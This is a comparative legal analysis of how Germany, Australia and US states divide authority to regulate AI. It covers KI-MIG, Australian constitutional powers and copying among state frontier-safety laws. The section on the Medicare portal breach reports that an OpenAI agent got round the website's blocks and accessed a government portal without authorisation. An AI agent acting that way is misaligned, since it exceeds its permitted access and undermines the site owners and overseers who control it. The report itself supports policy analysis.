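The law firm Cobalt (2026) warns companies not to overlook the transparency duties now that the high-risk deadlines have moved. High-risk systems already on the market in December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies therefore have a reason to release products before the December 2027 deadline.

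The Commission could not punish providers that ignored the model duties during the first year those duties applied. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to a regulation on EUR-Lex, the official legal database, the Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code. Under the procedure in force since 10 August, companies can comment on preliminary findings and see the Commission's file (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). No German authority, federal or Land, has comparable powers over a general-purpose model.

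### The Basic Law: who legislates and who carries out the law

Article 70 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives the Länder all legislative powers not assigned to the federation, but the federation has a long list of powers. These include a concurrent power over economic matters, including industry, trade, banking and insurance (Article 74(1) no. 11). A Land may legislate on a concurrent subject only while, and to the extent that, the federation has not done so (Article 72(1)). If valid federal and Land laws still conflict, federal law prevails under Article 31. In parts of environmental law, however, a Land may deviate from a federal statute.

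For economic matters, Article 72(2) also requires that a federal law be necessary, in the national interest, to create equivalent living conditions across the country or to preserve legal or economic unity. The Federal Constitutional Court applies this test strictly. In 2015 it struck down a federal payment to parents who kept small children out of publicly funded day care, because the payment did not require a national law. Bavaria then introduced its own payment.

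The federal government based its AI bill on the federal power over economic matters, arguing that uniform supervision would preserve legal and economic unity. This argument is convincing for companies, because a firm that sells the same hiring tool throughout Germany would otherwise face sixteen sets of procedures for one set of European duties. It does not extend to Land police or schools, because the federation has no general power to regulate them and meeting the necessity test would not create one.

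The Basic Law also separates making a law from carrying it out. The Länder carry out most federal laws with their own staff and at their own expense (Article 83), whereas in the United States federal agencies normally enforce federal law. Toy safety inspectors, for example, usually work for a Land, although the rules they enforce come from Brussels and Berlin. The federation may check that the Länder act lawfully (Article 84) and in a few fields, such as nuclear safety, may give them binding instructions (Article 85). Articles 86 and 87 cover the federation's own authorities, and Article 87(3) allows it to create a new central authority for any subject on which it may legislate.

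Federal and Land authorities generally may not take decisions jointly, a rule known as the prohibition of mixed administration. In 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against job centres run jointly by the federal employment agency and local governments, partly because citizens could not tell which level was responsible. The job centres could continue only because the federation and the Länder agreed to amend the constitution in 2010. The prohibition shaped the German AI law.

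### The implementing law

The EU had given member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The German cabinet adopted its bill on 11 February 2026, six months after that deadline, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The Bundestag, the federal parliament's elected chamber, passed it on 11 June. The official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published the law on 28 July as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Its main part, known as KI-MIG, divides supervision as follows.

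| AI system | Who supervises it |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring tool that a company builds on another firm's model | Federal Network Agency |
| Credit scoring at a bank | BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| AI in a medical device or toy | The authority already responsible for the product, often a Land authority |
| Software that a Land's police, schools or town halls use | An authority that the Land chooses |
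| AI that a broadcaster uses for journalism or advertising | A Land authority |
| Facial recognition by the federal police | An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |

The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy, supervises any AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. It receives and forwards complaints, and must run at least one regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out AI under official guidance. It also houses a centre that advises the other authorities. The centre can set up a committee of federal and Land officials and press for a common interpretation of the Act, but it cannot overrule a Land authority.

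The Länder objected to this division. In the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal parliament where Land governments vote, they asked the federation to take over most of the supervision. They feared that many small authorities would interpret the Act differently and compete for the same few experts. Their best example was tax software. The Länder develop it together, with one Land writing a program that all sixteen use, so up to sixteen authorities could assess the same program. The Bundesrat proposed that the assessment from the Land that wrote the program should be valid in every Land. It also asked for a clause allowing a Land to transfer its supervision to the federation by treaty.

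The federal government replied that it had serious constitutional doubts about a federal authority supervising how Land bodies use AI, and that the ban on mixed administration prevented its agency from deciding on a Land's behalf (Bundesregierung, 2026). It promised to consider the treaty clause and the rule on tax software, but the final law contains neither.

The two sides also disagreed about money. The government estimated the yearly cost at €33.1 million for the Länder and local governments and €15.9 million for the federation. It put the Länder's one-off costs at €28,000 in total, or €1,750 each. The Bundesrat called the one-off estimate unrealistic, and the government answered that it had surveyed Länder responsible for 76.5% of market surveillance work and scaled up the result. Even so, €1,750 seems very little for a Land that must create an authority to supervise its own police.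 The federation refused to contribute because, under the Basic Law, each level normally pays for its own tasks.

In June the Bundesrat's digital committee tried again. The Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) recommended sending the law to mediation between the two chambers and suggested Article 87(3) or a treaty as a basis for central supervision. Article 87(3) would support federal supervision of companies, including those that make medical devices. It is a weaker basis for supervising a Land's police, because the federation would be inspecting another government. A treaty avoids some of that difficulty because the Land would agree to it. The government had rejected a treaty mainly because it could not finish one before the EU's deadline, but that deadline had already passed when the cabinet adopted the bill. On 10 July the Bundesrat (2026) decided not to call for mediation,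 and the law went ahead.

Data protection authorities received a smaller role than they might have expected. The Act requires AI in law enforcement, border control, the courts and elections to be supervised by a data protection authority or another equally independent body. The federal government chose another body, a chamber made up of the Network Agency's president and vice-presidents, who may not take instructions from anyone when they act as its members. It argued in the bill that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of regulating products.

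The Bundesrat doubted that the chamber was independent enough to satisfy EU law. The doubt is reasonable, because the chamber's members also run parts of an agency that a ministry supervises. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Austria over a data protection commission whose managing member was a civil servant supervised by a superior, even though that member took no instructions on cases. The German government considers the chamber independent enough, and no court has yet ruled on whether it is.

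Land data protection authorities still enforce privacy law against AI systems that process personal data, and they coordinate with each other and with their federal counterpart. Supervisors under KI-MIG must involve them when a matter affects their work. A Land can also choose its data protection authority to supervise the Land's own police and offices under the AI Act.

Supervisors have weaker powers over public bodies than over companies. They may not fine public bodies, and they must normally let a body's superior authority comment before they act. If the body is a law enforcement authority, they may not skip this step even in an emergency.

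The Network Agency took up its tasks immediately, according to a July press release, *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026). The estimate in the bill was that the agency would need 43 posts for this work. But *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht 2026) reported in August that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, even though the agency had a growing list of laws to enforce. The high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, which gives the agency time to hire if it gets the money, but it already has to enforce the prohibitions and the transparency duties.

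### Police data in Hesse and Hamburg

The Länder are responsible for ordinary policing, so each Land parliament decides what software its police may use and on whom. A Federal Constitutional Court judgment of 16 February 2023 shows the scope and limits of this power.

Hesse's police used hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. It connects separate police databases and can reveal, for example, that a suspect once reported an accident involving another suspect's car. Hamburg had a similar law but had not started using such software. Both laws allowed the police to analyse stored data to prevent serious crimes, even without a specific danger. Journalists, lawyers and activists challenged the laws before the Court, supported by the Society for Civil Rights, a litigation group.

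The Court accepted that automated analysis can be constitutional, but held that combining data interferes with people's right to control information about themselves. This is true even if the police collected every item lawfully, because the combination can produce new knowledge and something close to a profile. How serious the interference is depends on the data and the method. Looking up one number plate in two files is fairly mild, while searching for unknown links among thousands of people, including witnesses and victims, is serious. The police may carry out such a search only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when facts point to a sufficiently specific danger. If a Land wants a lower threshold, its law must restrict the data or the methods accordingly.

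Neither law did so. The Court voided Hamburg's provision on preventing crime and let Hesse keep using its version under tight conditions until 30 September 2023. It also warned that self-learning systems, which may find patterns that no officer can trace, need special safeguards.

In the summer of 2023, Hesse passed a revised provision that set different conditions for different kinds of analysis, and it kept its platform. In December 2024 it also allowed AI in video surveillance, including live facial recognition in some cases. Hamburg, which had no working platform, later changed its police law to let officers use personal data to train AI, so a Land was regulating AI development, though only by its own police.

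The constitutional test still applies alongside the AI Act. A program can meet every European requirement for high-risk systems and still be unlawful in Hesse if no Land statute permits the police to use it. The Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, and even then a member state must first pass a law that allows it. In Germany, the Land parliaments largely make that decision for ordinary police work, so Hesse can permit the technology within the European limits while a neighbouring Land forbids it.

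Schools and broadcasting are also mainly Land responsibilities. A Land can decide whether its teachers may use AI to mark essays, but the Act treats many such systems as high-risk. It also prohibits software that infers pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Länder regulate private broadcasters and set up most public ones through treaties with each other, which is why KI-MIG lets them supervise AI in journalism. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, is an exception because it operates under a federal law.

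## Australia: national power over companies, with states free where it is unused

Australia's national parliament, like Germany's, has only the powers the constitution gives it. Section 51 of the constitution lists about forty subjects on which the national government, called the Commonwealth, may legislate, from lighthouses to marriage. The list does not include safety, technology or business in general. The states can also legislate on most of the listed subjects, and they hold the powers not given to the Commonwealth.

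The list restricts the Commonwealth less than it might seem to. Australia's highest court, the High Court, does not ask whether a national law is needed, whereas German federal laws on economic matters must pass a necessity test. Unlike Canadian courts, it also does not look for a law's main subject. An act that puts duties on companies is therefore a law about companies, even if its purpose is to prevent biological attacks. In 1976 the Court ruled that the Commonwealth, which had power over exports but not over the environment, could consider environmental damage on Fraser Island when deciding whether to let miners export minerals from the island's sand.

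### Powers that could support an AI law

The Commonwealth's most useful power for regulating AI is section 51(xx) of the Constitution, which covers foreign corporations and "trading or financial corporations" formed in Australia. In 2005 the Commonwealth used it to bring most companies' dealings with their workers under a national act, Work Choices. The states objected that another item in section 51 limits the Commonwealth to conciliation and arbitration of industrial disputes that cross state borders. The High Court rejected this argument by five votes to two in the Work Choices case (2006). Under the ruling, the Commonwealth can regulate a corporation's activities, relationships and business, and the people through whom it acts.

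After that ruling, the Commonwealth could make a company test a frontier model during training, delay its release or check a hiring tool for bias. The power covers foreign corporations whatever they do. It covers an Australian corporation if trade is a substantial part of its activities, and if the corporation has not started trading, the Court looks at its purpose. A start-up training its first model would therefore probably be covered, whereas Canada's AIDA might not have applied to it because it had no customers. Universities are usually covered too, because they charge fees and earn rent. A state body can also be a trading corporation. Tasmania's Hydro-Electric Commission was one because it sold electricity.

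A national law based on the power over companies would not cover a programmer who trains a model at home, a law firm run as a partnership, a state police force or a public school. The Commonwealth can regulate outsiders whose conduct affects a corporation, for example by forbidding them to steal its model weights, but the programmer's own project has no such effect.

The communications power fills part of this gap because it is not limited to companies. Section 51(v) covers "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services", which the High Court extended to radio in 1935 and television in 1965. Lawyers generally accept that it includes the internet. The power would support rules on offering a model for download or using one online, but not on training a model offline. Similarly, the national ban on deepfake pornography applies to people who send the images by phone or internet without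 consent, but not to someone who makes an image and keeps it on a laptop. Victoria and New South Wales have their own offences for creating such images.

The power over interstate and overseas trade, section 51(i), resembles the US commerce power, but Australian judges read it more narrowly. In 1965 the High Court let the Commonwealth license flights within New South Wales for safety, because they shared airspace with interstate and overseas flights. It did not let the national licence override the state's decision about which airline could fly a route. The Commonwealth could set conditions on selling an American AI model to Australians, and it might regulate AI training within a state that endangered interstate networks. It could not use this power to regulate a landlord in Perth who screens local tenants with software.

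The defence power, section 51(vi), lets the Commonwealth do more when the danger is greater. In 1951 the Court struck down a ban on the Communist Party because Parliament's statement that the party was a threat was not enough to prove it. In 2007 the Court upheld restrictions on a man who had trained with al-Qaeda, and accepted that defence includes protection against terrorism. A ban on training or releasing models that give serious help with weapons might be valid on this basis if the Commonwealth had evidence of the danger, and it could apply to anyone.

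Finally, section 51(xxix) lets the Commonwealth make laws about external affairs. In the Tasmanian Dam case (1983), the High Court ruled four to three that the Commonwealth could stop Tasmania from building a dam in a World Heritage area, because the law carried out a treaty that Australia had joined. Any such law must be suited to carrying out the treaty. Australia has also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which obliges countries to prevent anyone in their territory from developing such weapons. Parliament could plausibly use that convention to require developers, including individuals, to test whether their models help people develop biological weapons. The convention would not support a rule on hiring tools. The external affairs power also covers events outside Australia, so the Commonwealth can legislate about model training in California, although it may struggle to punish a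 developer that has no business or property in Australia.

| Power | Training | Release | Use | Who or what escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Individuals, partnerships, police, public schools |
| Communications | Only if it involves a network | If online | If online | Anyone working offline |
| Interstate and overseas trade | Rarely | If it crosses a border | Rarely | Dealings within one state |
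| Defence | If the danger is grave | If the danger is grave | If the danger is grave | Ordinary commercial harms |
| External affairs | If a treaty requires it or it happens abroad | Same | Same | Local harms that no treaty covers |

An act can rely on several of these powers, so a court can uphold it for companies even if it is invalid for individuals. None of these powers lets the Commonwealth seriously impair a state's ability to govern itself. The Commonwealth could probably require a state police force to protect the weights of a dangerous model, but not decide how the force deploys its officers.

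### When national and state laws conflict

Under section 109 of Australia's constitution, a state law is invalid where it is inconsistent with a Commonwealth (national) law. The two laws conflict directly if nobody can obey both, or if the state law takes away a right that the Commonwealth law gives. A state law can also be invalid because the Commonwealth has "covered the field", meaning that it intended its own law to be the only one on the subject.

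*Viskauskas v Niland* (1983) shows how strong the second rule is. The Commonwealth and New South Wales had both banned racial discrimination by businesses, and a business could easily obey both laws. But the High Court held the state's provisions invalid because the Commonwealth act was meant to be the complete law on the subject. In Canada, a similar provincial law would probably have survived. Within weeks, the Commonwealth Parliament amended its act to preserve state laws that could operate alongside it. A year later, the Court ruled that the amendment protected state laws from the time it was made but could not revive them for the period before.

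The safest course would be for an AI act to specify from the start which state laws it displaces. The Fair Work Act, which replaced Work Choices in 2009, does this for employment. It excludes the states' general industrial laws but saves their laws on subjects such as discrimination and work safety. An AI act could likewise exclude state rules on testing frontier models and save those on policing, hospitals and compensation. Without such wording, a detailed national scheme might displace state rules that Parliament had not considered. But a savings clause does not protect a state law that directly conflicts with the national one. If a national regulator gave a company the right to release a model and Victoria banned the release, the ban would fail.

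The Commonwealth can also free companies from state rules without setting its own rules in their place. In 1992 the High Court upheld a Commonwealth regulation that let contractors build a runway at Sydney Airport despite the state's environmental laws. A moratorium on state AI laws might therefore be valid if it gave developers a right to train models, much as US airlines have a right to set fares.

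Until the Commonwealth acts, the states have wide powers. Section 92 makes trade between the states free, but since 1988 the High Court has read it mainly as a ban on protectionism. That year it let Tasmania prosecute a trader for having undersized crayfish lawfully bought in South Australia, because the rule protected Tasmania's crayfish stocks, not its fishing industry. So Victoria could probably require that a model be tested for whether it can help with biological weapons before anyone offers it to Victorians. Developers would also find it harder to use xAI's free speech arguments, because the Australian constitution protects only communication about politics and government.

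### Cooperation between the Commonwealth and the states

Under section 51(xxxvii), a state parliament can refer a subject to the Commonwealth, which may then legislate on it for that state and any other that agrees. A referral can cover a broad subject or only the text of a particular bill, and it can have an end date. In employment law, every state except Western Australia has referred power over private employers that are not companies, so a café that a married couple runs as a partnership is under national law in Sydney and state law in Perth.

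States can instead pass matching laws. The Australian Consumer Law is set out in a Commonwealth act, which applies it to corporations. Each state and territory applies the same text as its own law, which also covers traders who are not companies, so someone who buys a faulty AI product has much the same rights whoever sold it. The Commonwealth cannot easily change the text alone, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned to consult the states on clarifying how it applies to AI. The scheme for work safety is looser. Governments agreed on a model act in 2011, and each was to pass its own version, which it could then amend, but Victoria never passed one.

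Two High Court cases exposed a weakness in schemes where national bodies enforce state law. In the 1990s Australian company law was formally a set of matching state laws, but federal courts heard many of the cases and a federal prosecutor brought the criminal ones. *Re Wakim* (1999) held that the states could not give federal courts power to decide cases under state law. In *R v Hughes* (2000), the Court allowed a federal prosecution under Western Australian company law, partly because the investments were in the United States, which linked the case to a Commonwealth power. The decision left serious doubt about prosecutions with no such link. In 2001 all the states referred power over company law to the Commonwealth.

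A national AI regulator could have the same problem if it enforced matching state laws against, say, a partnership in Hobart. The consumer law largely avoids this because state agencies enforce the state versions, and a referral would avoid it too. Neither arrangement is essential for regulating frontier developers, since nearly all of them are companies, but either could help with individuals who modify a downloaded model.

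### From voluntary guidance to planned national standards

In September 2024 the Commonwealth proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping, and allowed four weeks for comments (Minister for Industry and Science 2024). One option was a single AI act for the whole economy. In December 2025 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) instead favoured voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explains. A lack of constitutional power cannot explain the decision, because the corporations power would have supported most of the guardrails.

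The states made rules for their own agencies, which the Commonwealth would have found harder to regulate than companies. New South Wales began requiring internal assessments of public-sector AI projects in 2022, with outside review of the riskier ones, and Western Australia introduced its own risk assessments in 2024. A framework that all the governments agreed on that year encourages but does not require similar checks, according to iTnews' *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework*.

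New South Wales has also regulated private employers. In early 2026 it amended its work safety act to cover "digital work systems", a term that includes algorithms, AI and online platforms. A business that uses software to allocate work must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the software does not endanger workers' health and safety, for instance through excessive workloads or surveillance. Union officials with an entry permit can ask to inspect a system when they suspect a breach. The duties apply to partnerships, sole traders and state agencies as well as companies. National employment law does not displace them, because the Fair Work Act preserves state work safety laws. But the amendment has made the model safety laws less uniform, and a warehouse company operating in several states now has extra duties in New South Wales.

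That protection could change if the Commonwealth legislates on the same subject. In July 2026 the Australian Government published a list of AI safety priorities, which include safety at work, a digital duty of care and rules for government agencies' automated decisions, according to the legal scholar Henry Fraser. If Parliament wanted to keep the New South Wales rules, a national act on AI at work would need a savings clause.

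### After the Medicare portal breach

The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 was researching public spending on medicines and got round blocks on the website, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The government says the data were totals and have since become public.

Australian prosecutors would have had difficulty with the case because the main federal offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. Both are hard to prove if an agent acted without instructions. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

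One of the 18 recommendations the government accepted was therefore to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company intended the harm or knew about it. The corporations power would support the offence, which could cover a prototype the company had never released. Its drafters would still have to decide who is responsible when a customer has fine-tuned the model.

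The frontier standards announced on 10 November would apply before harm occurs. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, keep security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and follow updated standards as the technology changes. These duties would also cover training in California if the company wanted to operate in Australia. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, and the new regulator would impose the penalties. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where qualified testers would come from. The question is reasonable, because the institute had only recently appointed a general manager when Fraser wrote in July.

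A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties had wanted closer supervision. In October it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The second measure would do little about models trained entirely abroad. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting. He also said that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in ways it was not supposed to. The committee's final report in November backed the regulator and made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The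 government has set no date for introducing the frontier duties.

So far the states have argued with the Commonwealth mainly about data centres. The planned standards would apply in every state and territory, according to the law firm Maddocks, and would set conditions for AI training as well as for energy and water use. State and territory leaders agreed at a meeting with Albanese that large data centres need managing. In the meeting's communiqué, National Cabinet (2026) promised that national law will "complement, not duplicate" state planning and approvals, but did not explain how that law would treat state rules on AI safety.

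The Productivity Commission's *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* supports a national approach because a single state might otherwise take the benefits of data centres and leave the costs to others. But the Northern Territory's government has called federal plans to prevent new gas-fired power stations an "overreach", and Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* warns that agreement between governments "cannot be assumed". The Territory's legal position is weak because section 122 lets the Commonwealth make laws for a territory on any subject, a power it used in 1997 to override the Territory's law on voluntary euthanasia. A state has more protection. The Commonwealth could impose conditions on companies that build data centres there, but it probably could not order the state's planning officials to approve a site.

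## Trying rules in one state first

A common argument for leaving AI safety to the states is that one state can try a rule while the others watch. Justice Louis Brandeis made the best-known case for this in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma had required ice makers to hold a licence, which officials could refuse if a town already had enough ice. The Court struck down the law, but Brandeis would have let Oklahoma try it, because "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" and test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

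Trying rules in one state first works only if states try different rules, other governments can see the results, and those governments act on what they see. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, say a real experiment also requires someone to allow for other differences between the places compared, collect data and repeat the trial. They consider most state lawmaking far too haphazard to meet this standard.

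### Why a state might prefer to wait

The state that runs a trial pays for it, and the others can copy a success for little or nothing. Rose-Ackerman (1980) concluded in *Risk Taking and Reelection* that politicians who want to be re-elected will therefore experiment too little. They could lose office if a policy fails, so it is safer to wait for another state to try it first.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad 2013; journal version 2015) analyses the problem with a model of two states. Suppose, using the proportions from one of its calculations, that a trial of an AI audit rule costs $25 million and has a one-in-three chance of success, and that a successful rule is worth $100 million to each state that adopts it. If Ohio were alone, it would run the trial, because a one-in-three chance of $100 million is worth about $33 million.

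Now suppose Michigan is already testing the same rule. Ohio's own trial helps Ohio only if it succeeds and Michigan's fails. The chance of that is two in nine, which makes the trial worth $22 million to Ohio. The trial would cost $25 million, so Ohio waits. But it would also have been worth $22 million to Michigan, so the two states together give up a benefit of $44 million to save $25 million.

Ohio has more reason to run its own trial if Michigan's rule would suit it badly. In this example, Ohio runs one if the poor fit would cost it at least $25 million. If the cost would be lower, Michigan can still push Ohio into a trial by testing a rule that Ohio would not want to copy, and Ohio can do the same to Michigan. Both states then test rules more extreme than they would like, although both would gain from testing more similar rules.

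Callander and Harstad then add a national government that will later impose one state's rule on both. Each state now wants its own rule to be chosen, which gives it a reason to run a trial and to choose a moderate rule. The two states' rules may even become too similar. If both trials succeed, the uniform rule also forces one state to give up a rule that worked. In the example, the prospect of a national rule helps only if the states are fairly similar, with a misfit of less than about $12 million.

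Callander told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that state laboratories need such federal guidance. The model supports this less for a country with as many states as the United States. In the paper's extension to many states, leaving them alone is always better if the number of states is at least one divided by the chance that a trial succeeds. With fifty states, a national rule could therefore help only if each trial had less than a 2% chance of succeeding. The result can change if states benefit greatly from having the same rule, as they might when a developer sells one AI system to all of them.

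Free-riding may also have a benefit. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, points out that a state learns more from a new trial than from repeating its neighbour's, so states that do experiment may try a wider range of policies. Kotsogiannis and Schwager (2005), in *On the Incentives to Experiment in Federations*, argue that state politicians who hope for national office may innovate to show their ability.

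The best test of the electoral theory comes from American welfare reforms between 1978 and 2007. *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation* (Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann, 2021) found that governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election. It also found that governors with strong support experimented less than those with little. Both findings fit Rose-Ackerman's view that politicians see a trial as a gamble with their careers.

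Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, note that a central government can also experiment by running different policies in different regions. Wiseman and Owen give the example of the US Department of Agriculture, which responded to the 1930s dust storms by building research stations across the country to test ways of conserving soil. Rose-Ackerman suggested that a national government could instead pay states to look for new methods, or award prizes for good ones.

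### How laws spread among American states

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) traced the spread of 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020, on subjects from education to guns. For each state that had not yet passed a law, they checked every year whether the law was unusually common among nearby states, states with similar populations and economies, states that voted similarly for president, and states under the same party's control. They then estimated how well the law's prevalence in each group predicted whether the state would pass it.

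In the 1970s, adoption by nearby states best predicted whether a state would pass a law, with a coefficient of 0.36, against 0.10 for adoption by states that voted similarly. By the 2010s, the coefficient was 0.42 for nearby states and 0.48 for states that voted similarly. For states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, adoption by others under the same party had a coefficient of 0.64. A state had about a 5% chance of passing a given law in a given year. That chance would rise to about 9% if the law had spread very heavily among states under the same party, and to about 7% if it had spread heavily among nearby states.

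The older pattern is consistent with officials learning from their neighbours, but it could also arise because neighbouring states have similar needs and compete for the same businesses. The newer pattern is harder to explain by learning. When DellaVigna and Kim accounted for voters' opinions and migration between states, the coefficient for similar voting fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the one for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that between 1990 and 2020, a state where one party had just gained full control became about two percentage points more likely to pass a law that suited that party. They found no such effect before 1990.

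Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government offered to pay the full cost of expanding Medicaid at first and 90% later. Republican states tended to join late or not at all, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

DellaVigna and Kim could not observe whether most of the laws worked, so these results do not prove that states ignore evidence. But among the few laws that economists had evaluated, party mattered more over time whether or not the law was effective. States have also begun to adopt laws faster, which leaves less time for results to appear.

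DellaVigna and Kim simulated how an imaginary Californian law would spread to other states. If laws spread as they did in the 1990s, it was adopted mainly in the West. If they spread as they did in the 2010s, it was adopted in Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it.

### One template in three states

California's frontier safety law, SB 53, has so far spread in much the same way. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Democrats control all three state governments, although the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the Illinois law as bipartisan.

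All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review |
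| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

New York signed its law before California's took effect, so it copied California's text without any evidence of how that law worked in practice. It also gave up the chance to test a more distinctive rule. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. The final law dropped the ban and mostly follows California's. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and requires large developers to file ownership information with the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

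Illinois adopted both of these changes and added the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state also strengthened companies' internal channels for whistleblowers and barred its cities and counties from regulating AI.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see the three laws as an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". The second description is more accurate. A developer can use one safety framework in all three states, and a full report within 72 hours also meets California's normal deadline, although California requires notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The main extra burdens are the Illinois audit and dealing with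 three governments.

But the three laws are nearly identical, so comparing them will teach little about which rules work. Callander and Harstad's model offers one explanation for the similarity, which is that states that expect a national rule have a reason to adopt similar laws. According to Dougherty (2026), the Illinois law was meant to help create a national standard driven by the states, and lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A simpler explanation is that copying a finished law saves work and gives companies less to object to.

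Congress has also copied from the states. Bullock observes that parts of the June 2026 draft repeat SB 53 almost word for word. The draft uses California's 15-day deadline rather than the other two states' 72 hours. Like Illinois's law, it would require audits, but every six months and only by licensed auditors. Its definition of catastrophic risk drops the state laws' requirement that the risk involve a single incident, and its definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm.

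The choice of 15 days over 72 hours cannot have been based on results, because no developer had yet had to meet New York's deadline. So far, Congress can compare the text of the state laws but not their effects. If Congress overrode the state laws before 2028, Illinois's trial of audits would end before any audit had taken place.

### Colorado and Virginia

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in May 2024, would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to the end of June. In May 2026, before any company had to comply, the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions.

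Colorado therefore spent two years arguing about its law's wording and cost without producing any evidence about discrimination. Other states reacted to that debate. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it almost a year before Colorado's law was due to take effect.

Virginia has been cautious about auditors too. Early versions of its SB 384 would have licensed independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' safety work. The version enacted in 2026 only requires a legislative commission to study the idea. This looks like the waiting that Rose-Ackerman predicted, since Virginia can learn from Illinois's first trial without paying for its own. Waiting is also sensible because it is unclear who should be allowed to audit a frontier developer.

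Bullock expects the Illinois audits to work badly. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the law gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards. It refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which leaves much undefined in such a new field. Auditors could compete to be the least demanding. If Bullock is right, Virginia will have gained from waiting, provided that it learns from Illinois's experience.

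Many states are studying AI, but perhaps not very closely. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up AI committees and that 18 of these had published reports. The reports gave more space to benefits than to risks, which they often described briefly and vaguely. This is only indirect evidence about what states learn from each other, because a legislator may study California's law without any committee writing about it.

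### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 is the only one of the three frontier laws that developers have had to follow, and there is little public evidence on compliance. Bullock found in mid-2026 that xAI had met its duty to publish a safety framework with a document that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. Its competitors typically publish much more. California has no realistic way to make xAI publish more, because SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum quality.

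This is a useful result, and the June draft would provide a remedy by letting the Commerce Department set minimum standards for frameworks. New York's financial regulator will also have some power to make rules, though Bullock doubts it could supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal department could.

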